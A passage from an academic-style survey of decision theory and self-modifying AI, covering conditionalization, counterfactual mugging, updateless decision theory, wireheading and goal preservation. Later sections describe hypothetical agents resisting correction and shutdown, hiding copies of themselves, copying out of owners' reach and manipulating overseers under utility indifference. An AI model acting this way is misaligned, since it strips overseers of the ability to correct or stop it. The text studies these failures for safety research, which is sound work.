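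The same reasoning applies to other ways of revising beliefs. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents P. M. Brown's proof that, judged by the agent's present probabilities, no updating rule leads to acts with higher expected utility than conditionalization. With the payoffs above, the dishwasher is the better choice whenever the probability of fragility is below 0.2. A timid robot that lowers this probability only to 0.25 after a clear note keeps washing by hand and loses the whole 2.34. A robot that lowers it to 0.15 loses nothing here, but it would lose if the payoffs put the threshold at 0.1.

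Good's theorem assumes that gathering the evidence takes no time or money. The agent must be sure that it will conditionalize on the evidence and then choose by its present utility function. It must also know the possible results in advance and learn which of them is true. Finally, gathering the evidence must have no side effects, so neither the chances of the results nor the payoffs in one case can depend on what the agent would do in another.

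That last assumption can fail even in a simple bet. The proof treats P(E_i) as fixed, but in Arntzenius's baseball example, a predictor tells an evidential bettor whether she will win, and she hears "you will win" 90% of the time if she bets on the Yankees and 10% of the time if she bets on the Red Sox. The announcements lead her to switch from the Yankees to the Red Sox, so free information turns an average gain of 70 cents a game into a loss of 70 cents.

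### Sure losses and accuracy

David Lewis devised another argument, which Paul Teller published in 1973. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together lose it money whatever happens. A *diachronic* Dutch book spreads the bets over time. Suppose the robot's present probability that the cup is fragile, given a dull note, is 0.774, but its rule is to move only to 0.6 after hearing one. A bookie who knows this sells the robot two bets before the note sounds. The first costs $77.42 and pays $100 if the cup is fragile, with a refund if the note is clear. The second costs $5.40 and pays $17.42 if the note is dull. If the note is dull, the bookie buys back the first bet for $60, which the robot now thinks is fair. The robot loses $5.40 whether the note is dull or clear.

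| | Dull note | Clear note |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on fragility | −17.42 | 0 |
| Side bet on a dull note | +12.02 | −5.40 |
| Total | −5.40 | −5.40 |

If the robot's rule went above 0.774 instead, the bookie would reverse the bets. Conditionalization is the only rule that leaves him no opening.

The argument assumes that the agent has a definite rule, that the bookie knows it, and that the agent accepts every bet it considers fair without considering how the bets add up. It also assumes that disagreeing with one's earlier self is a fault. The philosopher David Christensen objected that a bookie can make a similar certain profit from a married couple who disagree about a probability, but that this doesn't make either spouse irrational. Some philosophers go further and deny that what one ought to believe now ever depends directly on what one believed before. Designers have a more practical reason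 to care about consistency over time, because a robot that buys a bet and later sells it back for less loses its own money.

Neither argument explains why conditionalizing would be good for an agent that cared only about the truth. *Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) tries to explain why. Like the other arguments surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, it uses the method of decision theory but replaces ordinary utility with a measure of how good it is to have certain beliefs in a certain world. If the measure is accuracy, one can score a probability by its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. A robot that gives a probability of 0.6 to "this cup is fragile" has an error of 0.16 if the cup is fragile and 0.36 if it isn't.

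Before the tap, the robot can calculate the expected error of each possible response to a dull note. The expected error is 0.400 if it stays at 0.3, 0.205 if it moves to 0.6, and 0.175 if it conditionalizes, which is the lowest of any response. Averaged over both possible notes, tapping and then conditionalizing cuts the expected error from 0.21 to 0.109.

Greaves and Wallace's theorem requires that the evidence had a positive prior probability. The encyclopedia's *Proof of Theorem 12* also makes explicit an assumption about the measure, called strong propriety. It requires that any set of probabilities, when used to calculate expected performance, gives a better result for itself than for any alternative. Squared distance has this property, but plain distance doesn't. If the error were the gap between the robot's probability and the truth, the robot would expect an error of 0.35 from moving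 to 0.774 and only 0.23 from moving to 1, so it should become certain that any dull cup is fragile.

Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that propriety cannot hold in epistemic decision theory as they think philosophers should understand it, which would undermine many results in the field. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) avoids a different weakness, reliance on the agent's own expectations. It argues that if an agent's probabilities conflict with its plan for revising them, some other combination of probabilities and plan is more accurate however the world turns out. This conclusion still depends on which measures of accuracy one allows.

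### Beliefs that change without evidence

All these arguments are about evidence, but drugs, faults and hackers can also change beliefs. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984 that covers any future belief, whatever its origin. His reflection principle requires an agent to defer to the opinion it expects to have later:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r

An agent that is certain it will conditionalize on true evidence can easily accept this. The robot expects to end up at 0.774 with probability 0.31 and at 0.087 with probability 0.69, and the weighted average of these is 0.3, its present probability.

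Christensen's counterexample is a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Suppose you know you have just taken it, and that in an hour you will be 99% sure that you can fly. Reflection requires you to give flying a probability of 99% now, conditional on your having that belief in an hour, but obviously you should not. Van Fraassen supported reflection with a diachronic Dutch book, and a bookie can construct one here by buying a $100 bet on your flying from you for $1 today and selling it back to you for $99 once the drug has taken effect. His certain profit is a reason not to bet with him, but it isn't a reason to believe that you can fly.

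The drug makes beliefs less accurate, but in 2013 Hilary Greaves described cases in which someone who wants accurate beliefs seems to have reason to adopt a false one. Emily is walking in a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. Each will come out with probability 1 − q/2, where q is the probability Emily assigns to there being a child in front of her. So all ten will come out if she is certain that there is no child there, and each has a one-half chance of coming out if she is certain that there is one.

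If Emily believes what she sees, the best she can do is give each of the other ten children a probability of 0.5, for a total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead makes herself certain that the lawn is empty, her total error is only 1, all of it about the child in front of her. Most people think she should still believe that the child she can see is there.

Konek and Levinstein reply in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* by distinguishing between evaluating a state of belief and evaluating the act of bringing it about. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so changing the world to fit other beliefs doesn't count in a belief's favor. On their view, accuracy might give Emily a reason to take a pill that hides the child from her, but it doesn't make the resulting belief rational.

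This suggests that a machine that can edit its own beliefs should accept only the changes that its present standards prescribe for the evidence it has received. The flying drug fails this test because having swallowed it is no evidence that one can fly. Emily's bargain also fails, since she has no evidence that the lawn is empty. A rise to 0.77 in the robot's probability that a cup is fragile passes if the robot tapped the cup and heard a dull note, but fails if the fault caused the rise without a tap. Unlike the machinery test, this criterion gives the same result whether the robot stores the belief in a database or in its weights.

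The criterion protects bad standards as well as good ones. If the robot starts out certain that its microphone never fails, conditionalizing on strange notes will never lead it to believe that the microphone is broken, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. An engineer who wants to replace that certainty with a more sensible belief is proposing a change that the robot's present standards do not prescribe. The robot may also lack the computing power to work out what its standards do prescribe. The criterion looks right for ordinary learning, where the standards are decent and the change is small enough to check.

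### Counterfactual mugging

Even when a change of belief passes this test, an agent may have reason to wish it would not act on the new belief. The best-known example is from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts people reliably, tells you that it tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega is asking you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of the game, and you will never meet Omega again.

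| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Once you have seen tails, paying costs you $100 and gets you nothing, so causal and evidential decision theorists who have updated on the coin both refuse. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential theorist can treat taking one box as evidence that it contains the money, but here she already knows how the coin landed, and paying gives her no evidence of a gain.

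A reader of Nesov's post offered a more familiar version. While you are out, your friend Bob spends $100 on a prize draw ticket for you. Only two tickets are left, and one of them wins $10,000. He picks the losing one and asks you for the $100. Most people would pay him. But others in the discussion pointed out that Bob is a friend whose future favours are worth having, and that he would presumably have given you the prize whether or not you were the sort of person who repays him.

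Good's theorem does not cover this game, because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. An agent that had to commit to an answer before seeing the coin would be $4,950 better off, on average, than one that sees the coin and then decides. Yet the second agent's belief that the coin came up tails is correct, and it is the belief its present standards prescribe given the evidence.

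### Choosing a policy without updating

Wei Dai's answer, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), became known as updateless decision theory. He describes an agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The agent compares what would follow from each output S could return on X. He treats the physical world as a larger program that runs S at certain points. Omega's prediction also depends on the output of S, so the agent takes into account both the prediction and the points where the world runs S. It never sets the probability of heads to zero.

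McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes a later version as a formula. Let f be a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, which is what a policy is. The agent calculates

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E ranges over possible histories of the world, U(E) is the utility of each, and M(f, E) is the probability that E occurs if the agent implements the mapping f. The agent finds the mapping with the highest expected utility, then returns that mapping's output for the input it receives. In Nesov's game the best mapping includes "on tails, pay", so the agent pays even though it knows the coin came up tails.

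Dai's first version chose an output only for the input at hand, which causes problems when two copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy receives the number 1 and the other receives 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and they win only if they choose differently. If each copy reasons only about its own number, both may choose A. An agent that chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs can win by choosing "A on 1, B on 2".

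Updateless agents still learn in the ordinary sense. Dai gives the example of an urn that contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best mapping from past draws to predictions gives the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. After a single red ball, that is 4/9, the same answer that conditionalization gives. The score after one sequence of draws does not depend on what the agent would have said after another, so the best mapping consists of the best answer to each sequence. Updating and updatelessness lead to different acts only when outcomes in one case depend on what the agent does in another.

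Much of the difficulty in using the formula lies in determining M. The agent has to know how the world would go if its program returned a different output, even though that may be mathematically impossible. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the answers and called the matter an open problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) treats policy selection and such logical counterfactuals as two separate insights that both need further research.

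### Does self-modification justify it?

Benja Fallenstein argued in 2010 that the best reason to be updateless comes from self-modification. An agent that expects to meet Omega tomorrow, and can rewrite its code today, maximises its expected utility by becoming an agent that pays Omega. If it expects many problems of this kind, it should become updateless in general, and someone who builds an AI should build it that way from the start. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* also argues for updatelessness on safety grounds, because an agent whose plans conflict with its later choices has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky.

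Fallenstein also described how an agent can lose money by always doing what looks best given its current information. Suppose it costs $1 to enter Nesov's game. Before the toss, the best plan seems to be to enter and pay on tails, so the agent pays the $1. When tails comes up, refusing to pay looks best. If Omega foresees this refusal, the agent loses its dollar and cannot win anything. An agent that can predict its own refusal would keep the dollar, but it would give up a game worth $4,949 to an agent that pays on tails.

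On this justification, an agent should judge policies by what it knows when it makes the change. In Fallenstein's example, Omega calculated a distant digit of pi a million years ago. If the digit was even, Omega predicted whether a certain AI would one day press a button. It destroyed the Earth if it predicted that the AI would not press, and turned the star Alpha Centauri purple if it predicted that the AI would. If the digit was odd, Omega wired the button to a device that destroys the solar system. To someone who knows nothing about the digit, pressing is the slightly better policy, because either policy loses the Earth half the time and pressing loses it a million years later. But the AI's designer can see that the Earth exists and that Alpha Centauri is not purple, so the digit is odd and pressing would kill everyone. Fallenstein concluded that the designer should build an AI that takes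 this into account. Like the causal agent that edited itself on Monday, the resulting AI ignores predictions that its maker had no chance to influence.

Fallenstein later gave up this restriction. Suppose Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so refusing to pay seems to do no harm. But if the sky had turned green, Omega would have predicted the choices of people under a blue sky who never existed. Those people would have reasoned as we do, and their refusal would have harmed the people who did exist. So one should pay even when the coin landed before one's species evolved.

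Another argument from the same post seems weaker. You wake in the year 2100 and Omega hands you a button that will hurt you badly if you press it. Omega gives people the button only if humanity is flourishing and it predicted that they would press, or if humanity has wiped itself out and it predicted that they would not. An agent that updates on having the button, and treats its own choice as evidence, infers that if it presses then humanity has almost certainly survived, so it presses. An updateless agent avoids this absurd result by noticing that a policy of pressing only adds pain. But a causal decision theorist who updates in the usual way also leaves the button alone, because pressing it causes only the injury. The example is therefore a problem for combining evidential reasoning with updating, but gives a causal decision theorist no reason to stop updating.

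The main objection to paying Omega in counterfactual mugging is that the $10,000 goes to other possible selves, whom the agent no longer believes in. The size of that gain also depends on the prior she started with. *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that in some other problems, an agent who decides from an earlier standpoint ends up with more, judged by her current beliefs. In counterfactual mugging, everyone who pays when asked leaves $100 poorer than those who refuse. This makes paying harder to defend than taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers tend to leave richer.

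Another forum participant proposed a symmetrical version of the game that removes this disadvantage. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. Someone who cares about her counterfactual self always finishes with $9,900, and someone who doesn't always finishes with nothing. But this shows only that caring about your counterfactual self is profitable when that self would also pay for your benefit. In Nesov's game, the agent on tails gets nothing back. An agent might also care about its other possible selves, but less than about itself. It would then pay Omega $100 for a counterfactual $10,000 but perhaps not for a counterfactual $101, whereas a fully updateless agent would pay in both cases.

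Whether paying is the better policy also depends on which predictors the agent expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is better only when 4,950 × (1 − p) exceeds 10,000 × p, which means p must be below about 0.33. Defenders of updateless decision theory reply that the puzzle stipulates Omega, and that No-mega's mirror image, who rewards payers, is just as likely. That is a fair answer to the puzzle, but it is less help to an engineer who has to write the prior into a machine and can't stipulate which predictors it will meet.

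*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes that an agent that pays is cooperating with its past self, and that this reason for paying is separate from decision theory. The recommended acts stay the same, but they become easier to accept for anyone who thinks a promise can bind a person who would now gain by breaking it. The proposal doesn't explain why an agent that made no promise should feel bound.

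For people who build AI agents, it may be more pressing to know which agents would choose not to modify themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies whether several versions of updateless decision theory would preserve their own properties when free to modify themselves, and sketches some basic results. The aim is to ensure that a system with safeguards has no motive to remove them. An updateless agent chooses its policy by its prior, so seeing how the coin landed gives it no reason to rewrite itself. But if its designers gave it a bad prior, it will keep using that prior to choose its policy, no matter how much it observes.

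## An agent that can replace its own goal

The agents in the last two sections changed how they would act or what they believed, but they kept their original goals. An agent might also be able to rewrite its utility function. If it would swap a hard goal for an easy one as soon as it found out how, there would be little point in choosing its first goal carefully.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost every goal-seeking system will protect its utility function from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. Suppose an agent that loves books considers becoming one that burns them. It hasn't changed yet, so it can judge the change only by its love of books. By that standard, a future of burning books is terrible, so the agent declines.

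In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro pointed out that the stakes of self-modification are unusually high. When a chess program edits itself, the edit affects every later game, whether it helps by speeding up learning or does harm by subtly shifting the program's goal. He therefore expects capable systems to study themselves closely before editing anything, and to state their goals explicitly so that later versions will serve those goals.

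He doesn't expect locks on an agent's code to work. If editing the code would serve the agent's goal, the agent will treat the lock as one more problem to solve. If its designers give it a revulsion to changing itself, it may build a separate agent to do the modified computations. If he is right, safety depends on what the agent's goal is and whether the agent keeps it.

### A chess player finds a bug

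Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds only for agents that calculate value in a particular way. In their model, each action also selects the agent's next policy or utility function.

One example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether the move was legal and whether anybody has just won, and the agent's utility is its reward. But a bug in the interface also lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

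Whether it does so depends on which utility function it uses to score the future, and on which policy it expects to be choosing its later moves. Let h be the history so far, a the action under consideration and e the next percept. Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and let u′ and π′ be the ones it would have after the action. The value Q of an action is the expected score of the next step plus the discounted value V of everything after it. Everitt and colleagues compare three versions:

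- hedonistic: Q(ha) = E[u′(hae) + γ V(hae; π)]
- ignorant: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γ V(hae; π)]
- realistic: Q(ha) = E[u(hae) + γ V(hae; π′)]

A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the whole future with its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that whatever policy it installs will choose its future actions.

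Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so a constant reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The chess player earns an average reward of 0.5 per step if it keeps its goal, but only 0.1 if it changes its goal, because it then no longer has a reason to play well.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes |
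| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 because it scores its future bad chess with the new function, which gives everything the maximum score. The realistic agent predicts the same bad chess but scores it by the reward.

### Why the three agents differ

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For the hedonistic agent (Theorem 14), changing its utility function to a constant 1 is optimal after any history, whatever move accompanies the change. Each step scores at most 1, so a plan is worth at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, and this plan reaches that maximum.

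The same theorem holds even for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how its successors will behave, because it still lets them score their own results. After the change, the agent may be harmless and indifferent to being switched off. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive so that it keeps getting a perfect score, and Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop.

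The ignorant agent predicts its later moves from its present policy, even when its plan would replace that policy. In the model, neither the percepts nor the utilities depend on what the agent has installed. Two plans with the same moves in the world but different successors therefore have the same predicted future and the same value (Theorem 15). The agent has no incentive to damage itself, but it has no incentive to avoid doing so either. If a slightly better chess move came with an edit that wrecked its policy, it would make the move. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can never affect the agent itself typically build agents of this kind.

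Only the realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted. According to Theorem 16, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would act badly after some percept, such as an unusual opening by its opponent. The model gives every percept a probability above zero, so this successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy. If the opening has a probability of 0.01 and the successor would lose 2 units after it, installing the successor lowers the expected value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.018. An optimal agent won't accept even this small loss, so its next policy must also act optimally after every percept it might receive. The same argument applies to each later policy.

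A realistic agent can still make harmless edits, such as installing a faster program that finds the same moves. Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. But ignorant agents also have such a policy, and a disastrous one may be equally optimal for them. Theorem 16 is more useful to an engineer because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent.

### What the theorem does not cover

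The guarantee holds only along the path the agent actually takes. For example, a chess player that never gives away its queen on purpose can install a successor that would play absurdly after doing so, because it calculates that the situation will never arise. This makes no difference while the agent chooses its own moves, but it could matter to an engineer who starts the successor from a position she chose.

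The agent must also know which of its actions modify it, and how. In the model, the next policy is an explicit part of each action, but a real agent might run a command without realising that it overwrites its utility function. Everitt and colleagues say that future work should replace this assumption with a general ability to learn about the consequences of self-modification.

The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its inputs. The realistic chess player won't edit its utility function, but it may edit the chess program so that it reports a win at every step. The agent's utility is the reward it receives, so false reports count as much as true ones, and tampering gives it a utility of 10. Everitt and colleagues use the word "wireheading" only for this kind of interference, which they don't count as self-modification. Omohundro discusses a similar case, a chess robot that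 counts its wins in an internal register. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number directly. He recommends defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, though that is hard for an agent that learns about the world only through its inputs.

Finally, "good" in the theorem means good by the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues admit that a realistic agent does well by this measure almost by definition.

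### Keeping the wrong goal

Like the kitchen robot with a mistaken goal, a realistic chess player will resist correction. Suppose its designers wanted it to teach children but mistakenly rewarded it for winning, so it beats every beginner instead of teaching them. When the designers try to correct its goal, the agent compares the 5 units it expects if it keeps the goal with the 1 it expects if they succeed. It should be willing to give up as much as 4 units to stop them, for example by spending time hiding a copy of its program. The same comparison made it refuse to exploit the bug, as its designers wanted, but here they want it to accept the change.

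The legal scholar Peter Salib thinks companies will routinely give AI systems an incentive to resist retraining and shutdown. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), he says that a system that does what its owner wants 80% of the time is worth much more than one that does so 70% of the time. Owners will therefore retrain misaligned systems or switch them off. Either outcome would be bad for the system's goals, so it has reason to resist or to copy itself out of its owner's reach.

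Realistic agents can also stop themselves from improving. Some designers want an agent to learn its utility function gradually from people, but an agent that judges the future by its current utility function will prefer to stop learning. Designers may also make an agent try unfamiliar actions so that it discovers its mistakes. The agent usually expects these actions to turn out worse than the one it currently prefers, so it may modify itself to stop trying them.

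For the problem of correction, Everitt and colleagues refer to the work of Nate Soares and colleagues, who in 2015 studied corrigibility. One proposal they considered, utility indifference, pays the agent for what it loses. Suppose the designers correct the goal by pressing a button. Let U be the original utility and C the utility under the corrected goal. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U. If somebody does, it gets

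C + E[U | not pressed] − E[C | pressed]

If the chess player expects a value of 5 when the button is left unpressed and 3 under the corrected goal, the designers add 2 to the value it gets under the corrected goal. It then expects 5 either way, so it has no reason to resist them.

But an agent that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed also has no reason to keep it working. It will leave a broken button unrepaired if the repair would lower its utility by even 0.01 units. The compensation for a press can also give the agent an incentive to manipulate the people who correct it, even though it no longer resists correction. Suppose it faces a weak opponent half the time, which is worth 8, and a strong one half the time, which is worth 2, for an average of 5. If it can provoke the designers into pressing the button whenever the opponent is strong, the games with an unpressed button are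 all worth 8, and the compensation raises the others to 8 as well.

### Agents that are almost rational

No real agent is a perfect optimiser. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens to Theorem 16 when the agent has one of four slight flaws: its choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, its utility function may be wrong by up to ε per step, its beliefs about the next percept may be wrong by up to ε, or it may discount the future too heavily. For each flaw, the paper gives the most value the agent could lose from step t onwards, with the utility at step t counted in full.

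The examples below use γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so the most an agent can lose is 10. In the last row, the correct discount factor γ* is 0.99, which raises the maximum to 100. In that row, k is the number of steps (about 6.6) after which the agent's own discounting halves the weight of a reward.

| Flaw | Largest possible loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 1.03 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
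| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
| Too much discounting | about (2(γ*)ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*) | 87 |

Only the loss from imperfect choices grows with time, and it grows exponentially. A loss of δ at step t reduces the agent's value at step 1 by only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's near-optimality guarantees only that this reduction is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

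Suppose an agent scores 1 whenever it takes the right action and 0 otherwise. It takes the right action for 66 steps, then turns itself into an agent that always takes the wrong one. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss discounted to the first step is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is within the permitted ε of 0.01. Yet anyone who depends on the agent from step 67 on gets nothing from it. Heavier discounting allows the collapse sooner. With the same ε, it can start at step 9 if γ is 0.5, but not until step 918 if γ is 0.99.

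The bound also applies to an average over all possible outcomes. An agent could install a successor that fails completely after an opening move that has a probability of 0.001. The agent loses 9 units if that move occurs, but its expected loss is only 0.009, so a nearly optimal agent might install such a successor.

The other three flaws do no extra damage over time because the agent still optimises perfectly by its own standards. It protects its slightly wrong goal or belief, as Theorem 16 predicts, so its error never grows. The error can still be large. The impatient agent in the table can lose 87% of the possible value, and it will never fix its impatience because, by its own standards, nothing is wrong. If an agent has several of the flaws at once, the bounds add up, and the total grows over time only if the agent's choices are imperfect.

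Tětek and colleagues stress that an imperfect optimiser deteriorates this badly only in the worst case. They contrast a self-modifying agent with one that cannot modify itself and so loses no more than ε at any time. That contrast depends on how one defines a good fixed agent. A program that can't edit itself could still be written to act well for 66 steps and badly afterwards, and it would look just as good at the first step. Tětek and colleagues exclude such programs by describing a near-optimal agent as one that stays within ε of the best in any situation it reaches. An agent that can modify itself may meet that standard at the start and then change itself so that it no longer does.

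Their model gives people no way to correct the agent, and they take the results as a reason for more research on corrigibility. An engineer who could inspect the program at step 67 and restore the original would limit the damage. But the better the agent is at preserving its goals, the more reason it has to stop her from doing this.

### When changing the goal is rational

Theorem 16 assumes that an agent's percepts don't depend on the utility function it has installed. This fails when another agent can see the utility function and react to it. A list of conditions for stable goals that circulates on AI forums begins with the same assumption, stated as a requirement that others care only about the agent's decisions and not its internal structure. The list also requires that the agent faces no social pressure to change, and that its own limitations and doubts about its future self don't affect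 what it wants.

Omohundro described three exceptions himself. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own utility function, such as maximising how long its stored utility function has the value zero. It might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use, if storing them takes a lot of resources. He considered both unlikely. In the third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds to its goals a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and shows this to a potential attacker as a deterrent.

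Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop this third exception and give three conditions that should cover most cases of rational goal change. The agent must expect the change to serve its old utility function better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its utility function. In their example, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that cares only about paperclips realises that its programmers are about to switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was safe. So it gives their wishes half the weight in its utility function and lets them see the change. It now expects to make more paperclips than if it had kept its goal and been switched off. The change solves the hitchhiker's problem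 because keeping the promise no longer goes against the agent's interests.

An agent might even change its goal to exploit its enemies' hostility. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to meet agents that will want to hurt it. It visibly changes its goal so that it hates green paperclips. Its enemies then make as many green paperclips as they can, which is terrible under the new goal but serves the original goal of maximising paperclips.

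Being unable to lie isn't always an advantage, however. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if it can't tell which it is. If everyone knows the AGI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence shows that the castle is weak. If destruction is a loss of 100 and a raid is a loss of 10, an AGI that can't lie loses 50 on average, while one that everyone knows can lie loses 10.

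The ability to change goals also makes an agent harder to trust. An AGI that breaks a promise can later rewrite itself to look reliable, so it has less to lose from a bad reputation. It could also hide a virus near its code that will restore the old goal once the other party is less cautious. The new version wouldn't want the old goal restored, so Miller and colleagues expect it to use resources to search for such viruses.

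Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds cases in which an agent gives up part of its goal to save the rest. A chess robot would normally resist attempts to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed.

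A series of such changes can leave an agent working against its original goal, even if each change is rational when the agent makes it. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and both adopt the average of their goals. Suppose the paperclip maximiser would make 30 paperclips alone but expects the alliance to make 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens to fight them unless they adopt its goal. If they fight, they can still make 40 of each, for an average of 40, but if they give in, they will make 120 thumbtacks and no paperclips, for an average of 60. Giving in is better by their averaged goal, so they adopt the third agent's goal, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips.

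This doesn't contradict Theorem 16, because a realistic agent would have considered the possibility of a third agent before it joined the alliance. But it might still have joined. If it had given the third agent a probability of 10%, the alliance would have been worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 paperclips, compared with 30 if it had stayed out.

Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could protect itself by building a restriction into each new goal, so that it accepts later changes only if they are also improvements by all its earlier goals. The paperclip maximiser would then have refused the third agent's offer. However, the restriction gives a partner less reason to trust a new goal, because the old goal can still block changes to it.

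If competition is fierce enough, an AGI may keep little of its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine many AGIs struggling to survive, each of which gives a share p of its utility function to being an attractive partner or a dangerous enemy. If a higher p brings more resources and any AGI that falls slightly behind dies, p will approach 1 for all the survivors. The AGIs would be better off agreeing on a limit, but each would gain by secretly exceeding it. An AGI that is much more powerful than all the others doesn't need to impress them and can keep its goal unchanged.

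### Would an AI decline to improve itself?

If an agent wants to keep its goal but can't be sure that an improved version will share it, it might prefer not to improve. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs will usually have this preference. The standard argument for fearing advanced AI is that a very capable system could have almost any goal, that it would seek power and resources whatever its goal was, and that nobody knows how to give it the right one. Salib points out that this argument doesn't depend on the creator being human, so an AI considering whether to build a better AI has the same reasons to fear the result.

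Salib first argues that an AI can't always preserve what it values by copying its goal into its successor, because goals often refer to the agent that has them. If an AI values the paperclips it makes itself, an improved copy will value the paperclips the copy makes, and the two will compete for steel.

His second reply applies even if the AI rewrites itself and leaves no rival behind. A system trained to maximize an objective function may learn to value something that was merely correlated with the reward. He cites an experiment in which an AI received rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped it earn rewards. When the researchers then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every available key before opening the last chest. In the same way, an AI trained to make paperclips might come to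 value bending metal. A successor that discovers casting is more efficient might come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure.

Omohundro expects self-improving systems to have an explicit utility function that they can inspect and pass on. Salib replies that current training methods scatter a system's learned goals across billions of parameters, where neither people nor the system can read them. If he is right, an AI could not improve itself safely until it had solved the alignment problem, which is how to give a system the goals one intends.

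Salib expects AI systems to acquire three abilities in order of difficulty: recognising the danger, improving themselves, and aligning their successors. Nearly everyone can understand why a powerful system with the wrong goal is dangerous, few people can advance the state of the art in machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that acquired the abilities in this order would work on alignment before improving itself. He therefore predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

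When a shorter version of the argument appeared on an AI forum, readers replied that many improvements carry little risk of changing a system's goals. An AI could buy faster processors, attach a calculator or a search engine, or run copies of itself that it deletes after each task. It could also make small changes and keep backups. Salib agreed that some improvements are safer than others, but thought the safe ones were less likely to transform what a system can do. He also argued that a successor with different goals would not want to restore the old version from a backup. That objection fails if the original keeps control of the backups until it has tested the successor, though testing is of limited use when nobody can read the successor's goals.

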